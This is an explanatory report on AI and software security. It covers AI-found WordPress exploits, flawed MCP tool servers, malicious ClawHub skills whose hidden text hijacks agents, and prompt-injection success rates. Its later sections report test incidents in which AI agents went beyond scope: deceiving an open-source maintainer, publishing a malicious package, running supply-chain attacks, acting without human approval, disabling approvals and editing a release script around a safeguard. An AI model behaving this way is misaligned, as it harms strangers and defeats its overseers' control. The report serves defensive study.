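Suppose the booking plugin also lets visitors search for free appointments. It looks them up with a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. If the plugin pastes the visitor's text into that command, a hostile visitor can enter text that the database treats as part of the command and use it to read unrelated data, an attack called SQL injection. A role check doesn't help, because every visitor is allowed to search. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.

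TrendAI's agents found several such flaws in queries that had comments marking them as safe for an automatic code checker. A conventional scanner that follows those comments skips the dangerous line, but a model can read the line and detect that the comment is wrong.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to run his own script. He might hide it in the name field of a booking, so it runs when an administrator opens the list of bookings. The script acts with the administrator's rights and can read the anti-forgery token on the page, so its requests pass all four checks.

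The table shows six of the most common types in Wordfence's report for the first quarter of 2026, with the usual repair for each.

| Type of flaw | Number | Share | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | 753 | 27.5% | Role check |
| Cross-site scripting | 736 | 26.9% | Display users' text only as text |
| PHP file inclusion | 349 | 12.7% | Load only files on a fixed list |
| SQL injection | 147 | 5.4% | Separate the command from the input |
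| Request forgery | 129 | 4.7% | Anti-forgery token |
| User-controlled key | 77 | 2.8% | Object check |

Role and object checks would therefore address about 30% of the flaws directly. They would also make some of the others less dangerous. If only administrators can reach a function with an SQL injection flaw, a stranger must first take over an administrator's account to exploit it.

The check itself can also be wrong. The flaw that Wordfence blocked most often, with ten million requests, was in SureTriggers, a plugin that automates tasks. Its authorization check didn't reject an empty value, so a stranger could create an administrator account.

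### WP2Shell: a flaw in the core

In June 2026, WordPress described its core as solid, and several people review each core update before release. The following month, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber reported a way for a stranger to take over a standard WordPress site with no plugins. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how he found it with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of OpenAI's July model that came with a paid subscription.

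Kues started with a prompt that OpenAI had published after using the model on a famous mathematical problem, the Cycle Double Cover conjecture. The prompt instructs the model to pursue several ideas in parallel, drop those that stall, and have agents challenge each other's findings. Kues adapted it for WordPress and allowed up to four agents at a time. He also removed the version history so that the model would study the code instead of looking for hints in old changes.

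The prompt stated as fact that WordPress contained a flaw of this kind, although Kues didn't know of one. It also told the model to work for at least six hours. Both may have mattered, since models in ExploitGym often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable.

The model found two mistakes in WordPress core that together allowed SQL injection without a login. A mix-up in the feature that handles batches of requests let input skip the usual validation, and an unsafe database query relied on that validation. A role check couldn't have prevented the injection, because the query belonged to a public function that lists a site's posts.

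Kues didn't believe the result at first, so he set up a new site on a remote server and told the model to fetch the administrator's email address, which it did within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to code execution. About four hours later, the model had a chain of steps that turned read access to the database into a new administrator account. An administrator can install plugins, so this amounts to code execution.

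The whole exploit took just over ten hours. Kues estimated that it cost about $25, an eighth of his $200 subscription, because the work used half of a week's allowance. The estimate excludes his own time, including the next day, which he spent working out what the model had done. OpenAI's computing costs may also have been higher than the subscription price suggests. Brokers who buy and resell exploits reportedly pay up to $500,000 for one like this, but one success at $25 doesn't show how many similar runs would find nothing.

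Kues chose the target, wrote the prompt, tested the first result and asked for the next step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* leaves out these decisions when it describes the process as entirely automated. Kues' claim that no researcher could have done the same in ten hours without AI is an expert's judgement that he didn't test. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) gives much of the credit to the prompt. To separate the prompt's effect from the model's, someone would have to run the same model with an ordinary prompt, and an older model with Kues' prompt.

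A separate team of three people had also reported part of the problem, the unsafe query, according to the release notes (WordPress, 2026). That flaw scored only 5.9 out of 10 for severity, compared with 9.8 for the batch flaw. A maintainer who ranked flaws by their individual scores could easily have left the query for later, even though it was essential to the attack.

WordPress released the fix on 17 July and forced automatic updates on affected sites. Matt Mullenweg, WordPress' co-founder, wrote in ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026) that hosting companies and content networks had protected the vast majority of sites by blocking the attack before the update went out. The full attack worked only on versions 6.9 and 7.0, but more than half of all WordPress sites had moved to 7.0 within two weeks of its release.

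Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first probing to 23:29 UTC on the day of the fix and the first clear attempt at SQL injection to 13 minutes later. Wordfence gave its paying customers a firewall rule that day, but users of its free version had to wait 30 days. In *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026), Ullrich reported that the early requests reaching his decoy servers only tested whether a site was vulnerable. CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 21 July, according to Rapid7.

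WordPress fixed more core flaws in August. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-792)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were already using one of them. The low number of core flaws in 2025 may therefore partly reflect how hard they were to find. Plugins remain the easier target, but a site without them is not necessarily safe.

### More reports than people can check

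Because flaws are now cheap to find, the people who receive the reports also have more work. Wordfence and Patchstack run bug bounty programmes, in which they pay researchers for reporting flaws, check the reports and pass the valid ones to the plugin's developer.

Wordfence received 486 reports in October 2025 (Wordfence, 2025). The number rose every month until it reached 1,718 in March 2026, then fell to 1,288 in April (Wordfence, 2026). If each March report took 30 to 60 minutes to check, as the findings from TrendAI's agents did, checking them all would take five to eleven people working full-time for a month.

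Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives a larger increase, 453% since October. The monthly totals show a rise of 253% from October to March, so Wordfence may have used an earlier or shorter starting period. The article also reports that researchers said they had used AI in 16% of submissions in late November and about 66% in spring. They get the same payment either way, so they have little reason to lie, though some may have become more willing to mention AI as it became normal.

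Many of the extra reports are duplicates. Jong writes that Patchstack has received more than 20 reports of the same flaw from different researchers, which suggests that their AI tools look for the same patterns. Other reports are wrong. One claimed that attackers could upload any file, but the plugin accepted only images. Jong also credits AI with better descriptions and proofs of concept, so valid reports may be easier to check than before.

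On 1 June, Patchstack stopped accepting most reports of flaws that require a contributor account or higher, which an administrator has to grant. It also began banning people for a week if they submit untested reports or uncorrected AI mistakes. WordPress made a similar change on 1 September for its own projects outside the core and the Gutenberg editor, according to Bluehost. Yu expects some programmes to accept reports only from invited researchers.

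These rules prioritize the most dangerous flaws but leave others without a reward. In the clinic example, the missing object check lets an editor redirect another doctor's bookings. A researcher who found this flaw would usually earn nothing under Patchstack's new rules, because an attacker needs an editor's account to exploit it. Someone who stole an editor's account could still use the flaw.

Wordfence has also automated part of the work. Its AI system PRISM had found 202 flaws by July, three months after launch. Another system, Eclipse, helps the staff sort reports from PRISM and human researchers. Automating the checks makes sense because a test site can confirm many flaws without a person, as TrendAI's system showed. But developers still have to write the fixes, and most plugin developers don't have a security team.

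### Repairs

WordPress.org has scanned every plugin update automatically since 27 October 2025. At first, only the plugins team saw the results, but WordPress (2025) announced a plan to email them to developers. The scanner can detect some simple mistakes, such as a missing anti-forgery token. Detecting a wrong role check is harder because the scanner doesn't have the clinic's rules to check against. The plugins team also uses AI in its reviews, but says it still depends on experienced people for judgement.

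In June 2026, WordPress also began delaying automatic plugin updates for up to 24 hours so that people and an automated reviewer could check the changes. Previously, updates went out as soon as the developer released them, which had become dangerous because someone had bought a group of trusted plugins to misuse them.

The delay also holds back security fixes. Patchstack found that attackers started using about half of the high-impact flaws within 24 hours of publication. It puts the typical time at five hours for the most heavily attacked flaws. A developer can wait to describe the flaw until the update has gone out, but the changed code may already be public, as it was with Firefox. WordPress expects to eventually cut the delay to minutes, and security fixes should be the first updates to benefit.

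Forced updates worked well for WP2Shell because WordPress had a fix ready and could send it to millions of sites. They can't help with the 46% of flaws that had no fix when Patchstack published them. For those, site owners have to add a firewall rule or remove the plugin. Ordinary firewalls are a weak substitute for a fix because a request that exploits a missing role check looks like normal use. In Patchstack's tests, hosting companies' defences stopped only 26% of attacks on WordPress flaws. Patchstack sells a competing product, but it is plausible that firewalls miss these attacks because the requests look normal.

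The simplest way for owners to reduce the danger is to remove plugins they don't need. Dr. Web's *300 Zero-Days in 72 Stunden* advises deleting inactive plugins instead of leaving them switched off, because their code stays on the server. Deleting them also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet, but a clinic that needs online bookings still has to run a booking plugin.

Giving plugins fewer permissions would limit the damage from the plugins that remain. A booking calendar needs access to its own appointments and settings, not the ability to create administrators or read the keys for other services. Those keys are becoming more valuable because WordPress 7.0 can store keys for paid AI services. Search Engine Journal's *Security Researcher* reports that Steve Jones, of the web company Equalize Digital, suggested giving each plugin only the permissions it needs, much as phones do with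 apps. Oliver Sild, Patchstack's founder, replied that this would probably require a major redesign. Plugins run as part of the site's own program, so WordPress has no boundary where it can enforce such permissions.

Hiding the AI keys outside the site wouldn't solve the problem either. Brian Coords, who works on the shop plugin WooCommerce, pointed out that malicious code on the site could still use the AI service through the site's own connection. WordPress would have to separate plugins from one another and control what each can request, which would break many existing plugins until their developers adapted them.

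## Plugins and tools for AI agents: permissions and malicious add-ons

Unlike a WordPress plugin, a tool server for an AI agent is usually a separate program, so its developer can check every request that arrives, but many developers don't. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live tool servers on the internet, 41% of which let anyone use their tools without a login.

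Three different things can go wrong with an agent's add-ons:

- A tool server contains a flaw that its developer overlooked, and somebody finds it, possibly with an AI model.
- The author of an add-on wrote it to rob whoever installs it.
- An honest tool brings in hostile text, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it using its user's permissions.

An agent can receive hostile text through a tool that is working as intended. This risk remains even after developers repair flaws and marketplaces remove malicious add-ons.

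### Flaws in tool servers

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, used GPT-5.4 to search 39,884 open-source tool-server projects and confirmed 106 zero-days. They reported all 106 to the developers, and 67 had CVE numbers by the time of the paper.

Their system first runs a conventional code analyser, which traces whether text given to a tool can reach a system command, a file or a web request without a proper check. GPT-5.4 then writes ordinary-looking requests to an agent connected to the server. It revises them until the agent calls the right tool with a harmful value and the effect appears on the test machine.

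One of the flaws was in bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a desktop. Its file-writing tool pasted the file's path into a command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path could add a second command. An attacker could use this to gain full control inside bytebot's container, though not automatically of the computer running it.

The agents often hindered these attacks by rewriting a suspicious value into a harmless one before calling the tool. In one case, the attacking system needed eight rounds of rewording to get its value through. A cautious model in front of a flawed server therefore offers some protection, but may not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

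In a comparison with two other scanners, the system raised no false alarms on 130 servers without vulnerabilities and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones, a published miss rate of 7.7%. But Sun and colleagues had found 67 of the vulnerable servers with the same system. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, and 16% is a fairer estimate of its miss rate.

A scan took 15 minutes per server on average. At that rate, scanning the whole set would take about 10,000 machine-hours, or nearly 100 for each confirmed flaw. The search found one flaw in every 376 projects, but it covered only three types of mistake. It left out faulty logins and permissions, so it would not have reported a missing role check.

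Tests on live servers found flaws far more often. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July and found 68 reportable flaws, or about one for every six servers. Padilla is an independent researcher working alone, and some of his evidence is indirect. For example, he inferred one flaw from a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3.

Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the servers he tested had no OAuth, the standard by which a user grants a program limited access to an account. This is compatible with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that 41% of their servers had no login and another 29% used fixed keys instead of OAuth, so about 70% had no OAuth. The rest of the difference may come from selection, since a server that requires a login is harder to test.

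People also find such flaws without AI. The software security company JFrog (2025) says its researchers found one in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote tool servers. A hostile server could use the flaw to run commands on the computer of anyone who connected. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote, but this figure doesn't measure how many people were at risk, because one user may download a program many times and only some versions had the flaw. Docker also calls this the first documented case of full code execution against such a program "in a real-world scenario", but JFrog reported discovering the flaw, not an attack that used it.

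Flaws may be discovered faster than they are fixed. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that flaws in tool servers take a lot of effort to fix and that maintainers respond late.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. Its users extend it with skills, which are written instructions for doing a task, sometimes with scripts attached. They share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub.

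In late January, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub and found that 341 of 2,857 skills (12%) were malicious. The campaign became known as ClawHavoc. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Antiy CERT, another security group, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February.

Attackers gave their skills names resembling popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings so the copies appeared above the originals. Once installed, a skill could direct the agent to collect passwords and keys from where programs usually keep them. Other skills had instructions telling the user to run a "setup" command that installed malware. The attackers wanted keys for AI services, login keys for other machines, passwords saved in browsers, and cryptocurrency wallets. *ASTELD* (2026) describes a weather assistant that stole keys from the agent's own settings file.

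The published counts differ:

| Malicious skills | Skills examined | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | 2,857 | Koi Security |
| 824 or more | Over 10,700 | Bitdefender, according to *ASTELD* |
| 1,184 or more | Not stated | Antiy CERT |

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) treats the 824 as an update by Koi itself. The sources also give different totals for the account that published the most malicious skills, 677 and 354, though the smaller number may come from an earlier count. All of these figures count skills rather than victims, so they show how easily attackers filled the marketplace but don't measure how much they stole.

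Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account at least a week old. *ASTELD* argues that attacks through skills are a new kind of threat because the harmful part can be plain language, which a code scanner doesn't recognise. This is true of some of the skills, but many delivered ordinary malware, which ordinary scanners have a reasonable chance of detecting.

### Hostile text

The same campaign includes the best documented real case of hostile text turning an agent against its user. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) reports that text hidden in the documentation of some skills made agents run malicious commands with tools the agents were already allowed to use, so the skills needed no permissions of their own. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

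Here the hostile text came with an add-on, but an email, a web page or a customer's message could carry it just as well. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and traced every attack on the tool layer to one cause, which he calls "principal trust inversion". Roughly, this means the agent treats an outsider's text as if it had the user's authority.

### A refund request

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant with a refund tool. The shop pays refunds as credit to a customer's account. The tool server uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, and this one can refund any of the shop's 200,000 orders. In simplified form, the tool looks like this:

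```
refund(order_id, account_id):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    add_credit(account_id, order.price)
```

The shop's developer knows this is dangerous, so he writes in the prompt that the assistant may refund only orders belonging to the customer in the chat.

A customer then asks for a refund on order 7731, which belongs to someone else. She says she placed the order from an old account and wants the credit on her new one. A good model will probably refuse. But if she persuades it, the model calls the tool with the order number and her account, and the server receives a valid request from the shop's service account. The request doesn't show who asked for the refund, so the server issues it.

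An instruction in the prompt influences what the model decides to request. A role check decides whether the server carries out the request, and it gives the same answer however persuasive the customer was. The repaired tool has that check:

```
refund(order_id, token):
    caller = check_token(token)
    if caller is nobody:                      refuse
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if caller.role is "customer":
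        if order.owner is not caller:         refuse
        if order.price > 100:                 refuse
    else if caller.role is not "staff":       refuse
    if order.refunded or order.too_old:       refuse
    order.refunded = yes
    add_credit(order.owner, order.price)
```

The token is a piece of data that the shop's website issues when the customer logs in. It proves her identity to the tool server. The software around the model attaches the token to each request, and the model never sees or writes it. If the model filled in the customer's identity itself, a customer could persuade it to use someone else's. For the same reason, the repaired tool no longer lets the model choose which account receives the money.

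The next table compares the two designs.

| Request | Rule in the prompt only | Checks in the tool server |
|---|---|---|
| A customer wants a refund on her own recent order | Paid | Paid |
| A customer wants a refund on someone else's order | Depends on the model | Refused |
| Hidden text in a customer's chat asks for refunds on 50 strangers' orders | Depends on the model | Refused |
| A stranger contacts the tool server directly | Paid, if the server requires no login | Refused |
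| A customer lies about damage to her own order | Depends on the model | Paid, if the order is recent and costs 100 or less |

The last row shows that even after the repair, the server can establish whose order it is but not whether the parcel arrived broken. Staff sessions are also riskier than customer sessions, because the staff role permits refunds on any order. If a hostile order note leads a staff member's assistant to request a refund, the request will pass the role check, so the shop may want a person to approve such requests.

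The stranger in the fourth row of the table is a realistic threat. Zhou and colleagues found a tool server for customer records that a company had meant for internal use but that required no login. Anyone who could connect to it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Instructions to the company's assistant could not have prevented this, because an intruder can query the server directly.

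OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. It reports that the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tasks are designed to provoke mistakes, so the rates in normal use should be lower. A written policy is clearly worth having, but even the better model still made some unauthorised transactions with one in place.

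### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves to a server that a request is legitimate. Its owner can limit what it permits, whose data it covers and how long it works. The shop's service account permits refunds on all 200,000 orders until someone changes the key, while a token that covers refunds on one customer's orders for ten minutes is of very little use to a thief.

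Short-lived tokens would also have reduced the value of what the ClawHub skills stole, since many would have expired before a criminal could use or sell them. They help less while the malware is still on the victim's computer, because it can steal each new token.

The Model Context Protocol has its own authorization rules, last revised on 28 July 2026. Its *Authorization* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) distinguish what developers must do from what they should do.

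| Measure | Status in the rules |
|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Checking that a token was issued for this particular server | Required |
| Passing the client's token on to another service | Forbidden |
| Requesting only the permissions that a task needs | Recommended |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| The inner workings of the server that issues the tokens | Outside the rules |
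| Deciding which customer may refund which order | Left to the developer |

The required measures apply only when developers choose to use authorization, and they are meant for servers reached over the web. A tool server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates directly with the agent should instead take its credentials from settings stored on that computer. The weather assistant on ClawHub stole keys from such a settings file.

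The check on a token's intended server stops a service from using a customer's token at another service. For example, the operator of a calendar tool can't present a customer's calendar token to the refund server. Because servers are also banned from passing tokens on, the refund server has to use its own credential when it contacts a payment company, and that credential may well cover every order in the shop. Even if the customer's token is narrow, the refund server still has to check that the order belongs to the customer before it uses that credential.

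Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the July revision as the largest since the protocol's launch. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, among other changes, the agent's software must now check which authorization server sent a reply, if the reply names one. This makes it harder for a hostile service to collect a login meant for a legitimate one, but it doesn't fix tools that never check the orders they receive.

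Developers can set up OAuth incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The sample probably overstates the problem, because the researchers couldn't test 316 servers behind strict company access controls. They also tested before the July revision.

### How often hostile text still works

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that puts malicious instructions into material the agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, presumably the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 10,000 comparable attacks, about 21 would therefore succeed, compared with 377 at the earlier rate.

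Astra's results against GPT-Red may not carry over to real attacks, partly because OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red or a close relative of it. People may also think of tricks that GPT-Red doesn't use.

The average success rate per attack also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time. In practice, attempts aren't independent. An attacker can try many versions in private, keep the one that works, and put it on a page that thousands of agents read.

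The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra's failure rate was about a third of Sol's on this test and about an eighteenth on OpenAI's own. The tests use different attacks and scoring, so the ratios needn't match, but one would expect this gap if Astra had learned the patterns of GPT-Red's attacks in particular. Gray Swan's attacks also predate Astra's release, and attackers can now tailor their attempts to the model.

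Even the lowest of these attack success rates is too high for the shop to rely on, because one successful attack could trigger refunds on 200,000 orders. The checks in the tool server limit a successful attack in a customer's chat to refunds on that customer's own recent orders.

### What a more capable model changes

Sun and colleagues provide direct evidence that the choice of model affects how many flaws an attacker can find. On the 130 vulnerable servers, the system succeeded on 120 with GPT-5.4 and on at most 88 with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, reached 80, so attackers don't need a leading model for many of these flaws. The much larger Qwen3 reached only 20 to 29, so size alone didn't decide the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached two at most, because it refused to write the attacks.

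We can safely infer that stronger models will also find the permission mistakes this system ignored, because models cheaply found large numbers of missing role checks in WordPress plugins.

There is much less evidence that model capability mattered on ClawHub. The attackers needed new accounts, copied names and fairly standard malware, and nothing in reports on the campaign suggests they needed an advanced model. A better model might let them publish thousands of skills that all look different and do their advertised job well. A more capable agent could also do more damage when following a malicious skill, because it can carry out longer instructions without getting stuck. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

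The newer model resisted hostile text better in the measurements. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against attacks, so an equally capable model without this training may not resist as well. Better models also help attackers. GPT-Red is a model that attacks other models, and Sun and colleagues' system revised its requests until the agent complied.

People will probably give more permissions to agents that seem reliable. If they do, the attacks that still succeed will be rarer but more damaging. And if agents came to read eighteen times as much hostile text, an eighteenfold drop in the failure rate would not reduce the number of successful attacks.

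### Marketplace controls

ClawHub scans its skills for malware and other dangers. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), it uses the malware service VirusTotal, NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector, and a language model that answers five questions, such as whether a skill requests credentials it doesn't need. SkillsMP, another marketplace, provides no evaluation data. *SkillProbe* (2026) adds that ClawHub scans skills only after publication, so a malicious skill can harm users before it is scanned.

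The scanners often disagree. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three of them on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found conflicting verdicts on 23,702, or 38%. They then had two experts judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the experts thought needed a closer look, VirusTotal 25%, and a conventional code scanner 22%. The experts would have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

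The experts flagged any skill with a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, so the quarter of apparently clean skills that they flagged aren't necessarily malicious. The 180 skills came from only 276 whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archive from March, so the rates may differ for ClawHub as a whole. Still, a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

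Human review is more thorough but hard to provide at this scale. ClawHub grew from about 33,400 skills in March to 65,175 in June, and 78% of these had no stars or comments. If a person needed ten minutes to check each of the 24,148 skills flagged by at least one scanner, the work would take about 4,000 hours, or more than two years full-time.

A marketplace could review the most popular skills first. The top 1%, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of all downloads, and one person spending an hour on each could review them in about four months. Attackers who inflate their download counts would get their skills reviewed sooner. But more than half of all downloads go to skills outside the top 10%, so many users would still install something that nobody had reviewed.

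Digital signatures can show that an add-on comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that no marketplace ties publications to a verified identity, so the twelve accounts behind ClawHavoc looked like any other new publishers. They could have signed all 1,184 of their skills. Signatures would be more useful with verified identities, because a banned publisher couldn't just open another account. But verification would also put off some honest volunteers.

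Even a careful review covers only the version the reviewer saw, and 41% of the skills on ClawHub have had more than one version. Users can protect themselves by pinning, which means keeping one exact version until they decide to change it. This stops malicious updates from installing automatically, but it also stops security fixes. Mitchell (2025), in *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems*, reports that version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixed the flaw, which affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Anyone who had pinned one of those versions stayed vulnerable until they changed it by hand.

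Pinning also works only for software that the user has downloaded. The operator of a remote tool server can change its code, or the tool description that the agent reads, at any time after the user has approved the tool. Padilla found that 42% of the remote servers he had confirmed in one round of tests were gone three days later. The agent's software can store a tool's description and ask the user again if it changes, but it can't detect a change in what the server does with the data it receives. The user's best protection against such a change is to send the server only a short-lived credential with narrow permissions.

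## Supply-chain tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the role of human approval

Role checks and short-lived credentials limit what an agent can do, but some actions are dangerous even when the agent is authorized to take them. Publishing software is one, because everyone who installs it runs the publisher's code. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that others will install. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing attempted such attacks on the real internet without being asked, and a maintainer stopped the most serious attempt by rejecting the code. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed supply-chain attacks in simulations before its release.

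### Nineteen actions that nobody authorised

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

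In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, offered malicious code to a public open-source project and tried to deceive the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the assigned task, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). Neither percentage is a reliable rate, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online.

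AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also went outside the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour. In its account of Sol's two actions, OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. A human tester would probably have understood that deceiving strangers wasn't part of the job.

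AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. Knowing this would help predict what the model will do elsewhere, but the maintainer had to deal with the same malicious code either way.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only three days later, on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it kept internet access off for the later Zero Energy tests, according to Mathur.

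### The package that ran on 15 systems

Two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

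Anthropic has since counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe as these.

A maintainer has to accept an outsider's change before it enters an open-source project. PyPI, however, publishes a new package as soon as its author uploads it, so nobody had the chance to reject this package before publication.

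AISI describes the margin in several of its cases as narrow, even with a maintainer reviewing the contribution, because it depended on people being vigilant. The project's rules required a person to decide, but a less careful person could have decided wrongly. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, points out that a maintainer usually can't see the agent's task or its reasoning. The agent's operator benefits from its initiative, while the maintainer has to work out whether the contribution is an attack.

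### Astra in simulation

AISI used what it had learned to build a safer test, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Other AI models simulated the response to every command, so the agent could not reach any real system. In each scenario, the agent was working on a difficult cyber challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be available by accident. AISI ran the tests without cyber safeguards, which it thinks would have blocked much of the behaviour.

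Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested, and the sources give two very different rates:

| Source | What it counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, on AISI's results | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's system card | Runs with out-of-scope attack behaviour, when the instructions didn't mention internet access | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
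| OpenAI's system card | The same, when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

The 29.2% figure in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) includes only complete attacks. OpenAI's count appears to be looser, since its system card describes a range of malicious actions. A looser count of the same runs would give a higher percentage, but OpenAI's is lower, so the two figures almost certainly come from different runs. Some of AISI's scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, like those a model receives when a long task no longer fits in its memory, and others did not. If one kind of scenario provoked more attacks, a different mix of the two would explain the gap.

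Comparisons within each set are more useful than either rate alone. In the set that produced the 29.2%, Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, so the newest model behaved worst. In OpenAI's decoy test, by contrast, Astra never attacked the decoys, while Sol did so in about half of runs. Good behaviour in one kind of test evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, even when both involve hard hacking tasks and tempting shortcuts.

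Instructions that clearly ruled out internet access cut the behaviour from 12% of runs to 0.4%. Anyone who gives an agent a difficult task should therefore state the limits explicitly. But 0.4% is still two runs in 500, which is too many when one run can harm thousands of people.

These results may not predict what Astra would do outside a simulation. The model often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognized that no real person could be harmed, the results are much weaker evidence of danger. But a model's judgment that its targets are fake is a poor safeguard, because in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they went out of scope.

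Astra often asked for permission (81%), according to OpenAI, but it sometimes (27%) went on after receiving only automated replies, without any human approval.

### A request is not a gate

An approval gate blocks an action until a person approves it, so the action won't happen even if the agent misreads a reply or ignores a refusal. A request for permission offers no protection if the agent can act without waiting for an answer.

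The written confirmation policy in OpenAI's office tests, by contrast, works only if the model detects that it applies. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions, but Astra leaked data about as often with it (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). A gate on outgoing email would hold a message even if the model failed to detect that the policy applied.

The agent also mustn't be able to turn off the approval requirement. In a simulation, OpenAI used Astra to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 cases as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user asked for a helper that would run every hour, repair failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

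In another case, a safeguard allowed releases only from the project's main version. The user wanted an emergency release from an unreviewed version, so Astra edited the release script to make an exception and tried to publish. The user had asked for the release, but whoever set up the safeguard had presumably intended it to apply in emergencies too. Such cases were rare, with about one flagged per 1,600 tasks, but they show that a safeguard's settings should be kept in a system that the agent has no permission to change.

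### Releasing a plugin update

Suppose the clinic's booking plugin runs on 40,000 websites, and its developer uses an agent to fix bugs and prepare updates. A malicious or badly broken update could reach all those sites within hours, so a person needs to approve each release. Most of the agent's other work, such as reading code, editing its own copy and running tests, doesn't need approval because the developer can undo it. An action needs approval if it affects other people, is hard to reverse or weakens a protection. For this plugin, such actions include publishing an update, adding someone to the list of people who can publish, and changing the approval requirement.

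To make the gate effective, the developer gives the publishing key to a separate release service, and the agent can only submit a package to that service. In simplified form, the service works like this:

```
publish(package, caller):
    if not may(caller, "submit releases"):               refuse
    approval = find_approval(fingerprint(package))
    if approval is missing:                              refuse
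    if approval.expired or approval.used:                refuse
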